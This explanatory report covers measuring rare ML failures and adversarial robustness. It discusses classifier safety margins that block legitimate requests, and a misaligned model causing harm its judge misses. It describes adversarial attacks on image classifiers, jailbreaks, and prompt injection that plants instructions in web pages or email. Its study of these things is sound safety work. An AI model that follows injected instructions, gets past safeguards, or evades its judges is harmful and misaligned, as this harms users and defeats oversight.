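The researchers find a and b by fitting a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test. −ln T(n) then shrinks by the same factor every time n grows tenfold. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, so the forecast exponent is 2.67 for 10,000 queries and 1.78 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries should therefore cause a failure in about one answer in 60, compared with one in 10,000 for the worst query in the test.

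To test the forecasts, the researchers generated up to 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which can be calculated without sampling any answers. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the sizes they tried. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, which is the dangerous kind of error because it makes a release look safer than it is. A simpler method, which fits a log-normal distribution to all the queries instead of to the highest ten, was too low in 72% of cases.

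The typical error was a factor of ten, but some errors were much larger. The average error over all sizes was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts were off by at most one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by more than three on average.

In a smaller but more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for useful instructions. In cases where no test query had an elicitation probability above 0.5 but a later query did, the forecasts predicted this 75% of the time. None of the experiments extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, while going from a test of 1,000 queries to a day's use of a popular model would require a factor of a million.

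*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, a 2026 conference paper, analyses the forecast error mathematically. The method typically overestimates risk, which fits the 34% figure. But its forecasts can be too low when the test set misses a rare kind of query with a high failure probability. For example, if one query in 10,000 belongs to a kind that always fails, a test of 900 queries has a 91% chance of containing none of them, while 90,000 queries will contain about nine. When the test contains none, the line through its ten highest scores is fitted only to other kinds of query, so the forecast doesn't account for these failures.

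### Rare answers to a single request

The forecasts require an elicitation probability for every test query, and measuring a very low one by repeated sampling is also a rare-event problem. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to measure these low probabilities. The request is fixed, and x now stands for an answer. P(x) is the answer's probability under the model being tested, and Q(x) is its probability under a less safe version of the same model, which gives harmful answers more often. The testers sample answers from the less safe version, use a separate judge model to mark the harmful ones, and weight each of those by P(x)/Q(x).

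For a language model, this ratio is a product of one factor per token. If the two models' probabilities differ by only 5% at each of 200 tokens, always in the same direction, the ratio reaches about 17,000, and a single answer can dominate the estimate. The proposal therefore has to give harmful answers often but otherwise resemble the original. Angell and colleagues blend the less safe version with the original and use a tenth of the requests to choose the blend with the most stable weights.

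Angell and colleagues tried this on their 313 harmful requests, many of which drew a harmful answer only after repeated attempts. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to reproduce the probabilities measured from 10,000 answers per request. They could estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary answers would have only a 5% chance of including a harmful one.

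This comparison cannot confirm estimates much below one in 10,000, since at that rate 10,000 ordinary answers contain only about one harmful answer. For one request, Microsoft's Phi-4 had an estimated probability of about five in a trillion of giving a harmful answer. That figure is too small to check by sampling, and an error in the proposal could change it greatly.

It also applies to one exact wording. Angell and colleagues had another language model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without any attempt to get around the refusals. For one request, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% with the most harmful rewording. A developer therefore needs estimates for many queries. If F(t) is the share of queries whose probability of a harmful answer is at most t, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds t is

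1 − F(t)ⁿ

Angell and colleagues calculated F from 30% of the reworded requests and used it to predict the worst case among the other 70% fairly accurately. This was the easiest kind of prediction to get right, because the same model had reworded both sets of requests.

### Methods from later in 2026

Importance sampling depends heavily on the choice of proposal, and several researchers have tried to avoid this weakness. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri extrapolate instead of using weights. They move step by step from the model under test towards a less safe variant, measure the failure rate where failures are common, and extend the trend back to the original model. If the rate is 10% four steps away and falls tenfold with each step back, it should be one in 100,000 for the original. On Qwen 3 4B, a small Alibaba model, this took a thirtieth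 as many answers as ordinary sampling.

In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) extrapolate from a single measured point. They calculate the slope from how quickly the failing answers lose probability as the model moves back towards the original. They tested versions of Qwen3-8B trained to write secure code, and counted insecure code as a failure. For 37 of 41 failure rates, the estimate was within a factor of three of a direct count.

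They also reweighted the same answers by importance sampling, and their results include a real case of the false comfort in the stop-sign example. In some tasks the insecure code could take several forms, and the less safe model rarely wrote the forms that were typical of the original. In one such task the true failure rate was about 12 in 100,000. Reweighting gave an estimate of 1.3% of that rate, and the upper end of its 95% interval was only 2% of the true rate. In another, a single occurrence of a rare form made the estimate eleven times too high. Extrapolation did much better in the first task, with an estimate 31% too high, but elsewhere it gave an eighth of the true rate in one case and five times the true rate in another. Reweighting worked well when the test contained nearly all the forms of failure that occur in the original model. Reichherzer and colleagues could check this only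 because they had also counted the original's failures directly, which is impractical for anyone who needs the method.

Yang and colleagues keep importance sampling and train the proposal model. The model cannot learn from a failure so rare that it never appears, so they use a substitute signal that rises as an answer gets closer to the failure. They estimated rates as low as one in a billion. For events between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, with training included. Most of the events were the appearance of a particular word, because the true rates of such events can be calculated from the model's token probabilities. This allowed an unusually strong check of the estimates, but a word is much easier to define and steer towards than a harmful plan. If the substitute signal favours only some of the routes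 to a failure, the proposal will sample the others too rarely, and Yang and colleagues warn that this can happen even when the weights in a finite sample are stable.

A different approach, called splitting, divides a rare failure into a series of more common steps. If F₁, F₂ and so on up to Fₘ are increasingly severe events, each included in the one before, and Fₘ is the failure itself, then

p = Pr(F₁) · Pr(F₂ | F₁) · … · Pr(Fₘ | Fₘ₋₁)

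Testers can estimate a failure rate of one in a million by defining six levels of increasing severity, the last being failure, where one in ten of the cases that reach each level go on to the next. They can estimate each of these probabilities from a few hundred cases if they start from cases that have already reached the previous level. This requires a severity measure that varies by degree, such as a car's distance from a lane closed for road works, rather than a record of whether the car entered the lane.

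Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, split by the severity of the response and vary the prompt. One measure of severity is the length of the answer, since extremely long answers waste computing power. They only need to send prompts and read answers, and in some cases 200 evaluations were enough. But their prompts come from a mathematical construction, not from users, and they describe their results as reference measures for comparing models rather than estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in use.

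*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that generates many answers in parallel, pausing at intervals to copy those that seem to be heading for a failure and drop some of the others. The method adjusts the answers' weights so that the total probability stays the same. All the text comes from the original model, so no proposal model can distort it. The estimate is correct on average however badly the testers judge which answers are likely to fail, but poor judgement makes it less precise, and it can still be far too low in almost every run.

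Methods that search for failing inputs often find none when the true failure rate is between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, so they estimate it as zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reduces this problem by splitting in the space of activations, the numbers that a network computes between its input and its output. The paper also proposes a way of scoring estimators that can penalise underestimates more than overestimates. When underestimates are penalised heavily, a method that regularly overestimates the risk can score better than a more accurate one. This is often the right ranking for a safety decision, although a developer who always overestimates will also spend effort on failures that hardly ever happen.

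Dorman and colleagues studied how often a small model trained on children's stories writes text that is very hard to read. Their method repeatedly rewrites parts of an answer and accepts or rejects each change by a rule that favours extreme scores. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on the events they were studying, it found no examples of any event rarer than about one in 100,000.

The methods differ in the access they need and in what has to be true for their estimates to be right.

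| Method | Access needed | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Pernice and Aranguri | Token probabilities of the model and a less safe variant | The trend in the failure rate continues back to the original |
| Reichherzer and colleagues | Token probabilities of two versions of the model | The logarithm of the failure rate stays on a straight line |
| Yang and colleagues | The model's parameters | The substitute signal favours every important form of the failure |
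| Eshra and colleagues | Answers only | Severity has degrees, and the constructed prompts are relevant |
| Liu and colleagues | The model's activations | Severity has degrees, and activations indicate early where an answer is heading |
| Parulekar and Liu | The model's activations | A fitted distribution describes the activations that real inputs produce |
| Dorman and colleagues | The ability to regenerate an answer from any point | A numerical score leads gradually to the failure |

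An outside auditor of a commercial model could use only the method of Eshra and colleagues, unless the developer gave more access. Running two methods with different assumptions on the same failure is a sensible precaution for developers with full access. In the worst cases that Reichherzer and colleagues report, a large gap between the extrapolation and reweighting estimates would have shown that at least one was wrong.

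### Fixed inputs, fallible judges and unknown failures

A low failure rate applies only to a particular distribution of inputs. If the distribution shifts, engineers who know the new one can recalculate the weights used in the estimate. But adaptive adversaries choose their inputs after seeing how the system behaves, so those inputs don't follow a fixed distribution.

Errors by the judge, which decides whether each output is a failure, limit how accurately a low failure rate can be measured. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, and the model fails once in a million answers. The measured rate will be about 100 times too high. Importance sampling will not help, because it estimates how often the judge flags answers, including harmless ones. Uesato and colleagues avoided the problem with a simulator that registers every fall, and Reichherzer and colleagues with programs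 that check the code. Angell and colleagues had to rely on a language model as judge. They warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could cause harm that the judge does not recognise, which would make the estimate too low.

The most serious limit of these methods is that they can miss failures unlike any the testers know. Weaker versions of an agent, less safe variants of a model and substitute signals all direct the test towards familiar kinds of failure. For example, a predictor trained on the failures of Waymo's earlier software would have had no basis for selecting tests with school buses, because the school-bus fault came with an update.

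Part of the test should therefore consist of ordinary cases. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside their method and using the random tests' result if they find several failures, which at most doubles the amount of testing. In the stop-sign example, about 500 of the 1,000 pictures had no low sun and were close to an ordinary sample. If the reader made no errors on them, the rule of three supports the claim that it fails on fewer than 0.6% of such pictures. This claim is much weaker than one failure in 100,000, but it also covers failures nobody has thought of.

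Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues for methods that do not depend on finding a failing input, because there are too many possible inputs to search thoroughly. Such methods could detect a broader range of failures than any search. Parulekar and Liu's work with activations is a step toward such methods, but their experiments used very small networks of at most four layers.

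## Inputs chosen by an adversary

An adversarial input is one that someone has designed to make the system fail, such as a stop sign with tape placed to mislead the sign reader. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses this broad definition, which depends on the input's origin rather than its appearance. If the wind had blown the same tape onto the same spot, the sign would be a rare input but not an adversarial one.

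Many researchers call an input adversarial only if it was made by slightly changing one that the system handled correctly. By that definition, a spam email written from scratch to get past a filter is not adversarial, even though an adversary wrote it. This narrower meaning goes back to a 2013 experiment.

### Small changes to pictures

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took a picture x that a network classified correctly, chose a wrong label l, and looked for the smallest change r that would make the network give that label:

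minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l

Here ‖r‖₂ is the length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. The exact solution is hard to compute, so they approximated it with a search that uses the network's gradients. The search resembles training, except that it adjusts the picture instead of the parameters.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" reports that, for every picture and network tested, a barely visible change could make the network misclassify the picture. In one group of examples, AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled every altered picture an ostrich. On handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1, typical changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable but still allowed 51% accuracy, so the direction of a change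 matters far more than its size.

Changes designed to fool one network also fooled others. When Szegedy and colleagues altered digits to fool a network with two layers of 200 units, a separate network with two layers of 100 units misread 20.3% of them. Larger random changes caused no errors in the second network. An attacker without access to a company's sign reader can therefore build a similar one, find changes that fool it, and try them on the company's cars.

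Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed the weakness mainly to the fact that networks behave in a largely linear way. A linear model multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker moves every number by ε in whichever direction hurts, the total shifts by

ε Σ|wᵢ|

A 224-by-224-pixel colour picture consists of about 150,000 numbers. If the weights have an average size of 0.01 and each number changes by 4/255 of the brightness range, the weighted sum shifts by about 24, which would change almost any decision. No single pixel changes enough to be noticeable. The explanation also led to a fast attack that needs only one gradient step.

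### What the attacker wants, knows and can do

A claim that a system is secure has to specify the adversary. A threat model describes what that adversary wants, knows and can do, and Gilmer and colleagues set out the main choices for attacks on a trained model.

An attack is targeted if the attacker wants a specific wrong answer, such as a stop sign classified as a speed-limit sign, and untargeted if any wrong answer will do. In the white-box setting the attacker knows the model's parameters and training data, while in the black-box setting the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, perhaps a limited number of times.

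The inputs an attacker may use fall into five ranges. In the first two, the attacker starts from an input that somebody else supplies.

| Permitted input | Limit on the attacker | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | People must see no difference from the original | Gilmer and colleagues found no convincing one |
| Content-preserving change | The original content must survive | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright detector |
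| Non-suspicious input | The input must look genuine to a person | A disguise for a face-recognition camera, with guards nearby |
| Content-constrained input | The input must contain or do something particular | Spam that has to deliver its advertisement |
| Unconstrained input | None | Unlocking a stolen phone that checks its owner's face |

The boxing example shows that attackers often don't need to hide their changes from people. Viewers of an illegal stream will put up with a cropped picture or a strange border. The taped stop sign is similar, since drivers will still recognise it and few will question the tape.

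The last choice is whether the attacker or the defender moves first, and whether the game repeats. Someone running a spam filter, for example, can look at this morning's spam and update the filter by the afternoon. Gilmer and colleagues call on researchers to state which situation they mean, because a defence that is adequate in one can be useless in another.

### Recorded attacks and adaptive adversaries

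Suppose the sign reader's engineers obtain a program that puts tape on pictures of stop signs without using any information about their reader. However clever the program is, its pictures come from a fixed distribution. The engineers can generate 20,000 taped signs, train the reader on half and test it on the rest, and the test score will soundly estimate its accuracy on that program's output. They could also train a separate detector to recognise the program's style of taping.

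An adaptive adversary waits until the new reader is on the road, studies it, and searches for tape positions that still fool it. These pictures depend on the reader's parameters, so their distribution didn't exist when the engineers trained it. If the engineers retrain on these pictures too, the parameters change, and the same search will produce different pictures. The reader can score perfectly on recorded attacks and still fail completely against this attacker, who discards every input that the defence handles.

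In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained networks on pictures altered by the one-step attack. When the permitted change was large, the networks learned the peculiarities of those alterations and had no robustness against an attack that took several steps.

By 2018, three papers by Nicholas Carlini, Anish Athalye and David Wagner, in different combinations, had shown that 18 published defences were less robust than their inventors had reported. Gilmer and colleagues explain that these defences relied on the standard search methods getting stuck, and that a better search could still find inputs that fooled the model. If a defence scores higher when the attacker knows the model's parameters (the white-box setting) than when the attacker doesn't (the black-box setting), the white-box attack was probably poor, because an attacker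 who knows the parameters can always ignore them.

Defending against attacks that have already been seen makes sense when the defender can keep responding to new ones. Gilmer and colleagues praise an early spam filter built to handle the deliberate misspellings that spammers were using at the time, even though it would have failed against a perfect opponent. A car maker that updates its sign-reading software every few months has a harder task, because the software has to withstand whatever attacks people invent between updates.

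### Are small-change games about security?

Gilmer and colleagues count well over fifty papers in which the attacker receives a random test picture and may change it by at most a fixed distance ε. Many of these papers present this as a security problem, but Gilmer and colleagues object that hardly any real attacker works under these conditions.

The stop sign is their main example. Someone who wants driverless cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or put a bag over it. This takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and on every make of car. Signs also fall over in storms, so a car needs a way to cope with a missing sign in any case.

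They also point out that an attacker who can submit ordinary pictures can keep trying until the model gets one wrong. Many defences against small changes lower accuracy on ordinary pictures, which makes this crude attack easier. The usual distance measures also match human perception poorly. Shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel is a large change by any of these measures, but people barely notice it.

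Gilmer and colleagues attacked a network that Mądry and colleagues had built to recognise handwritten digits, which had the best defence known at the time. When they altered only the background, leaving the digits clearly legible, the network got every picture wrong. In a cruder attack, they drew a line across the picture at a random angle, and needed a median of six tries to cause an error.

Ian Goodfellow, who helped start research on small changes, co-wrote the critique but disagrees with part of it. Goodfellow thinks security depends less on how many inputs a model gets wrong than on how easily an attacker can find and repeat an error, and whether the error also works on other models. The one-step attack finds such errors almost every time on an undefended network, although they make up a tiny share of all possible pictures. Goodfellow also defends research on small changes as basic research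 that may help security later. Small changes were meant in the 2014 paper as a toy problem that is easy to score, in the hope that a solution would carry over to harder problems. The critique reports that the solutions found by 2018 had not carried over.

Both sides can be largely right, because we learn more from failure in the simple game than from success. An attacker with more freedom can usually still make an invisible change, so a system that fails against invisible changes will fail against that attacker too. But success against invisible changes leaves the tape, the bag and the drawn line untested. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) apply this reasoning in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, arguing that if nobody can protect a classifier of tiny photographs against small changes, protecting much larger models may be impractical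 or even impossible.

### Training against the worst change

Mądry and colleagues turned the simple game into a single objective for training. With w for the parameters, ℓ for the loss, and S now for the set of changes the attacker may make, it is

min over w of E[ max over δ in S of ℓ(f(x + δ), y) ]

The inner part is the attacker's problem of finding the change δ that most raises the network's loss on a given picture. The outer part is the defender's problem of choosing parameters that keep the resulting loss low. The objective takes the worst change to each picture but averages over pictures drawn from the input distribution, so a network can score well and still fail on a rare kind of picture, even without an attack.

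Adversarial training works on both parts in turn. For each training picture, the procedure first attacks the current network. It starts from a random small change, computes how the loss would respond to each pixel, and moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises the loss:

x ← Π(x + α sgn(∇ₓ ℓ))

Here α is the step size, sgn keeps only the sign of each rate of change, and Π brings any pixel value that has changed by more than the rules allow back within the limit. After several such steps, the procedure takes an ordinary training step on the altered picture with its correct label. It then attacks the next picture using the updated parameters. The training examples therefore adapt to the network as it changes, unlike a collection of recorded attacks.

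A classifier with two features is small enough to follow by hand. Let y be +1 for a stop sign and −1 for anything else. The first feature, x₁, describes the outline. It equals y in 90% of pictures and −y in the other 10%, where a hedge or a poster misleads it. The second, x₂, is a faint brightness pattern that always equals 0.1y. The classifier computes

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and answers "stop sign" if s is positive. Its loss is ln(1 + e^(−ys)), and the attacker may change each feature by up to 0.2.

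Ordinary training favours the faint pattern because it always matches the correct label. Suppose training produces the weights w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 20. A typical stop sign (1, 0.1) then scores 1 + 2 = 3, and one with a misleading outline (−1, 0.1) scores −1 + 2 = 1. Both scores are positive, and the other pictures have the same values with opposite signs, so accuracy is 100%. But the attacker can lower either score by 0.2 × (1 + 20) = 4.2, to −1.2 and −3.2, and can raise the other pictures' scores by the same amount, so accuracy under attack is 0%.

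Now take one step of adversarial training on the typical stop sign. The attack turns (1, 0.1) into (0.8, −0.1), and the loss rises from 0.05 to 1.46. A training step of size 1 adds 0.77 times the altered features to the weights:

w₁ = 1 + 0.77 × 0.8 ≈ 1.61

w₂ = 20 + 0.77 × (−0.1) ≈ 19.92

A training step on the unaltered picture would have raised both weights slightly. Under attack, the faint pattern indicates the wrong answer in every picture, so training lowers w₂ nearly to zero, while w₁ settles at about 2.1. The classifier now relies on the outline alone. It is right on 90% of ordinary pictures and also 90% of attacked ones, because the attacker can only move x₁ from 1 to 0.8.

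The ten points of lost accuracy come from giving up a feature that was perfectly informative until someone interfered with it. The protection fails if an attacker can change a feature by more than 1, because the attacker can then reverse the outline as well, and accuracy drops to zero again.

Researchers can find the worst change to an input exactly for a linear model, but not for real networks. Mądry and colleagues restarted their attack from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures, and it always ended at similar losses. This is good evidence that gradient-based attacks rarely miss a much worse change, though a different kind of attack might still find one.

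Network size also affected robustness. Small networks that could learn the ordinary task gave the same answer to every picture when trained against a strong attack. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, a large network reached 95.2% accuracy with ordinary training. With adversarial training, it scored 87.3% on unaltered pictures and 45.8% under the strongest attack tested, which could change each pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels. On handwritten digits, where the attack could make much larger changes, adversarial training gave 98.8% accuracy on unaltered pictures and 89.3% under the strongest attack.

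### Proving that no small change works

Even after adversarial training, a better search might find more errors. A certificate for a given picture proves that no change within a stated distance alters the classifier's answer. In 2019, exact proofs were practical only for networks of moderate size. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) avoided this limit by proving a guarantee for a modified classifier instead.

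Randomised smoothing adds random noise to a picture many times, runs the original classifier f on every noisy copy, and gives the most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ for each pixel value. If the most common answer has probability p_A and the runner-up has p_B, then no change shorter than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With only two possible answers, the formula reduces to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). If σ is 0.5 and 90% of the noisy copies come out as "stop sign", the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. At 99%, it is 1.16.

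The proof for two answers considers the most unfavourable classifier possible. The attacker's change δ moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies. Among all classifiers that answer "stop sign" on a share p_A of the original cloud, the one that suffers most from the move divides the space with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Its share of "stop sign" answers after the move is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ)

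and this stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Any real classifier does at least as well, so the proof needs no knowledge of how the network works. Cohen and colleagues also show that no larger radius is possible if p_A and p_B are all one knows about it.

The probabilities have to be estimated from samples. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of each picture to guess the most common answer and another 100,000 to find a lower limit for its probability. They accepted a 0.1% chance that a certificate would be wrong. Certifying one picture took 110 seconds. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the certified radius can't exceed about 3.8σ.

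They reported these results on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. A picture counts towards certified accuracy only if the prediction is correct and certified for at least the stated radius.

| Radius | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy of the same classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

More noise allows a larger radius but hides more of the picture, which is why ordinary accuracy falls as well.

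These radii are small. A change of length 0.5, spread evenly over the roughly 150,000 numbers in a picture, alters each by about a third of one brightness level, whereas attack tests on ImageNet usually allow four levels. A strip of tape that alters 2,000 of those numbers by half the brightness range produces a change of length about 22, far larger than any radius in the table. A one-pixel shift or a small rotation can also produce a change too large for the certificate to cover.

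A certificate also does not establish that the answer is right. The sign reader may give the same wrong answer for every picture within the radius, and on the road nobody supplies the correct label. An attacker can instead try to prevent the sign reader from answering. The practical version of the method abstains when no answer is clearly the most common, and Cohen and colleagues note that a well-chosen change within the radius can make it abstain often. If a car stops whenever its sign reader abstains, an attacker could use such changes to block a junction.

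### Image classifiers in 2025 and 2026

Researchers compare defences on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every model with the same set of four attacks, called AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard with undefended ones. The table gives the most robust model on each collection and the best accuracy of any undefended model on unaltered pictures. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes.

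| Collection and largest change per pixel | Best undefended model, unaltered pictures | Most robust model, unaltered pictures | Most robust model, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 99.5% | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 96.1% | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 91.0% | 78.8% | 62.1% |

On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack has risen from 45.8% in 2017 to 75.3%, even though the later figure was measured with AutoAttack, a more demanding test than the one Mądry and colleagues used. But the newest model on the leaderboard dated from 2024, so it shows no progress from the two years before Bunzel's comparison.

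The best undefended models often have better designs than the robust ones, so adversarial training does not account for the whole accuracy gap. For ImageNet, Bunzel compared each of the 30 robust models with an undefended model of the same design. The robust models were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered pictures, which is less than half their average gap to the best undefended model.

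An undefended model can be good at its task and have no robustness. In the tests of *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025), CLIP, a widely used model that matches pictures with text, correctly classified 59.7% of unaltered ImageNet pictures, but 0.0% under attack with changes of up to 4/255. The paper's defence, which alters each picture before CLIP classifies it, raised accuracy under attack to 24.6% but lowered accuracy on unattacked pictures to 41.9%.

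Whether a robust model is the better choice depends on how many of the pictures come from attackers. Suppose an undefended model gets every attacked picture wrong, as CLIP did, and all errors are equally harmful. Based on the figures in the table, the most robust CIFAR-10 model is then the better choice once attackers supply more than about 7% of the pictures. For ImageNet the threshold is about 16%. For a model that reads road signs it could be far lower, since an error that an attacker causes at a busy junction may do much more harm than an ordinary one.

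Perfect accuracy under attack is the wrong target, because an attack can change a picture so much that its original label no longer fits. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people CIFAR-10 pictures that had fooled their best network, and estimated that this happens in roughly a tenth of cases, so human accuracy under the same attack would be only about 90%. The study was small, but it suggests comparing the 75.3% with about 90% instead of 100%. Bartoldson and colleagues also project that the accuracy of much larger networks would level off near 90%.

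A network can also be robust to small changes and still classify pictures differently from people. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested four robust ImageNet classifiers, the best of which scored 79.7% on unaltered pictures and 62.3% under attack. They generated 1,008 pictures on which two of the classifiers confidently disagreed, with one labelling a picture a lion and the other a race car, for example, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each classifier agreed with people only about half the time on the pictures where it was one of the two that disagreed, while the majority choice of other people matched a person's choice 85% to 87% of the time.

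The average over the four classifiers had to be 50%, because whenever a person sides with one classifier in a pair, the other is wrong. None of the four did noticeably better than the others, which is the useful finding. Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other robust models that had played no part in making the pictures. These models agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. This comparison is fairer, and it still shows a clear gap on pictures that small-change tests never include.

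### Language models under expert attack

Developers train language models to refuse certain requests, and a jailbreak is an input designed to get past such safeguards. In Gilmer and colleagues' terms, the attacker has an almost unconstrained choice of input. The attacker does not have to stay close to an original text, so certificates of robustness to small changes offer little protection. The attacker usually has only black-box access, but can try again after every refusal.

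In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the British government's AI Security Institute reports finding vulnerabilities in every system it tested. But for certain kinds of malicious request, the expert effort needed for a jailbreak differed by a factor of 40 between two models released six months apart. Both models fail on a strict worst-case measure, but the difference in effort could matter a great deal to a company worried about amateurs with little time, and it may be enough to send some capable attackers elsewhere. The institute also found that safeguards vary considerably between models, so the best result can't be generalized to the rest of the field.

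In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's jailbreak tests for cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share not refused fell nearly fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%. These figures cover only the model's own refusals, but OpenAI also uses separate classifiers to detect misuse and reviews activity afterwards. A request that the model does not refuse may therefore still fail.

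A refusal rate of 91.5% also applies only to the set of attempts that was tested. An expert who learns from each refusal may succeed much more than 8.5% of the time, or may always fail with a request that the model refuses consistently. OpenAI's safety documentation for Astra describes tests with both recorded and adaptive attacks. The company retested the model against jailbreaks from earlier periods to check whether old repairs still hold, then ran new rounds of automated attacks with its latest attacking systems.

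Anthropic reports that it found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Claude Fable 5.1. This is weaker evidence than a rate of successful jailbreaks, because it depends on how long and how skilfully people searched and on what counts as critical. What counts as a jailbreak had already been disputed for an earlier model, Fable 5. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker announced a jailbreak shortly after that model's launch, and Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real one. Unless two parties define failure beforehand, they can agree on everything the model wrote and still disagree on whether a safeguard failed.

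Image classifiers lose some accuracy when they are made more robust, and language models face a similar tradeoff. Anthropic describes a safety margin around the requests its classifiers are meant to stop. A wider margin catches more disguised attacks but also blocks more people with legitimate questions. Anthropic chose a wide margin for Fable 5.1 because of the model's abilities in cybersecurity. Its classifiers block fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's did at launch, but are still more likely to intervene than those of Claude Opus 5. A developer could reach a refusal rate of 100% by refusing everything, so a refusal rate means little without the share of harmless requests that the system blocks.

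A model can become safer without refusing more harmless requests. OpenAI reports that Astra handles difficult requests from real use and from human testers more safely than its predecessor and also refuses fewer harmless requests.

In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material, such as a web page or an email, that a model will read while working for a user. The attacker may have to keep the text from looking suspicious to the user, and the user has done nothing that would justify suspending their account. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 withstands these attacks better than Sonnet 4.6.

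No developer claims to have solved the problem. 0DIN, which keeps a catalogue of jailbreaks, quotes Anthropic as suspecting that "perfect jailbreak resistance is not currently possible for any model provider". Developers therefore also try to limit what an attacker can gain from persistence. OpenAI applies stricter settings to accounts it considers higher risk, and a company that runs its model on its own computers can repair a weakness for all users as soon as it learns of it. A developer that publishes its model's parameters can do neither for downloaded copies, which people can study for as long as they like.

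## Whether rare failures and adversarial failures are one problem

A sign-recognition system may misread a stop sign that is half covered in snow or one that somebody has taped to mislead it. Hendrycks treats unusual events and adversaries as separate research areas but suggests that they might be unified, because a system built to withstand the worst an adversary can do may also cope better with unusual events. Calling them one problem can mean that the same flaw causes both kinds of failure, or that the same remedies work for both. The evidence is considerably better for a common flaw than for common remedies.

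### From errors in noise to the nearest error

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that we should expect small adversarial changes to fool any image classifier that makes some mistakes on randomly disturbed pictures. They define both kinds of robustness using the same error set E, which contains all the inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Corruption robustness is the probability that a randomly disturbed picture falls outside E. Adversarial robustness is the probability that an ordinary picture lies more than a distance ε from the nearest point in E.

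For a linear classifier, which has a flat boundary between its answers, one measure determines the other. Take a correctly classified picture at distance d from the boundary and add Gaussian noise, an independent random amount with standard deviation σ for each pixel value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters. That part follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, so the noisy picture crosses the boundary with probability

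μ = Φ(−d/σ)

where Φ is the same normal distribution function as in randomised smoothing. Solving for d gives

d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

Suppose the classifier gets 1% of noisy pictures wrong at σ = 0.1, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The nearest error is then about 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.23 away. Noise on a picture made of n numbers has a typical length of σ√n, which is about 5.54 for a CIFAR-10 picture, where n is 3,072. The classifier is right on 99% of pictures at that distance and still has an error more than 20 times closer. This is possible because random noise is spread over 3,072 directions, almost all of them harmless, while an attacker puts the whole change into the one direction that leads to the boundary. With only three numbers per picture, typical noise would have a length of 0.17, less than the distance to the nearest error.

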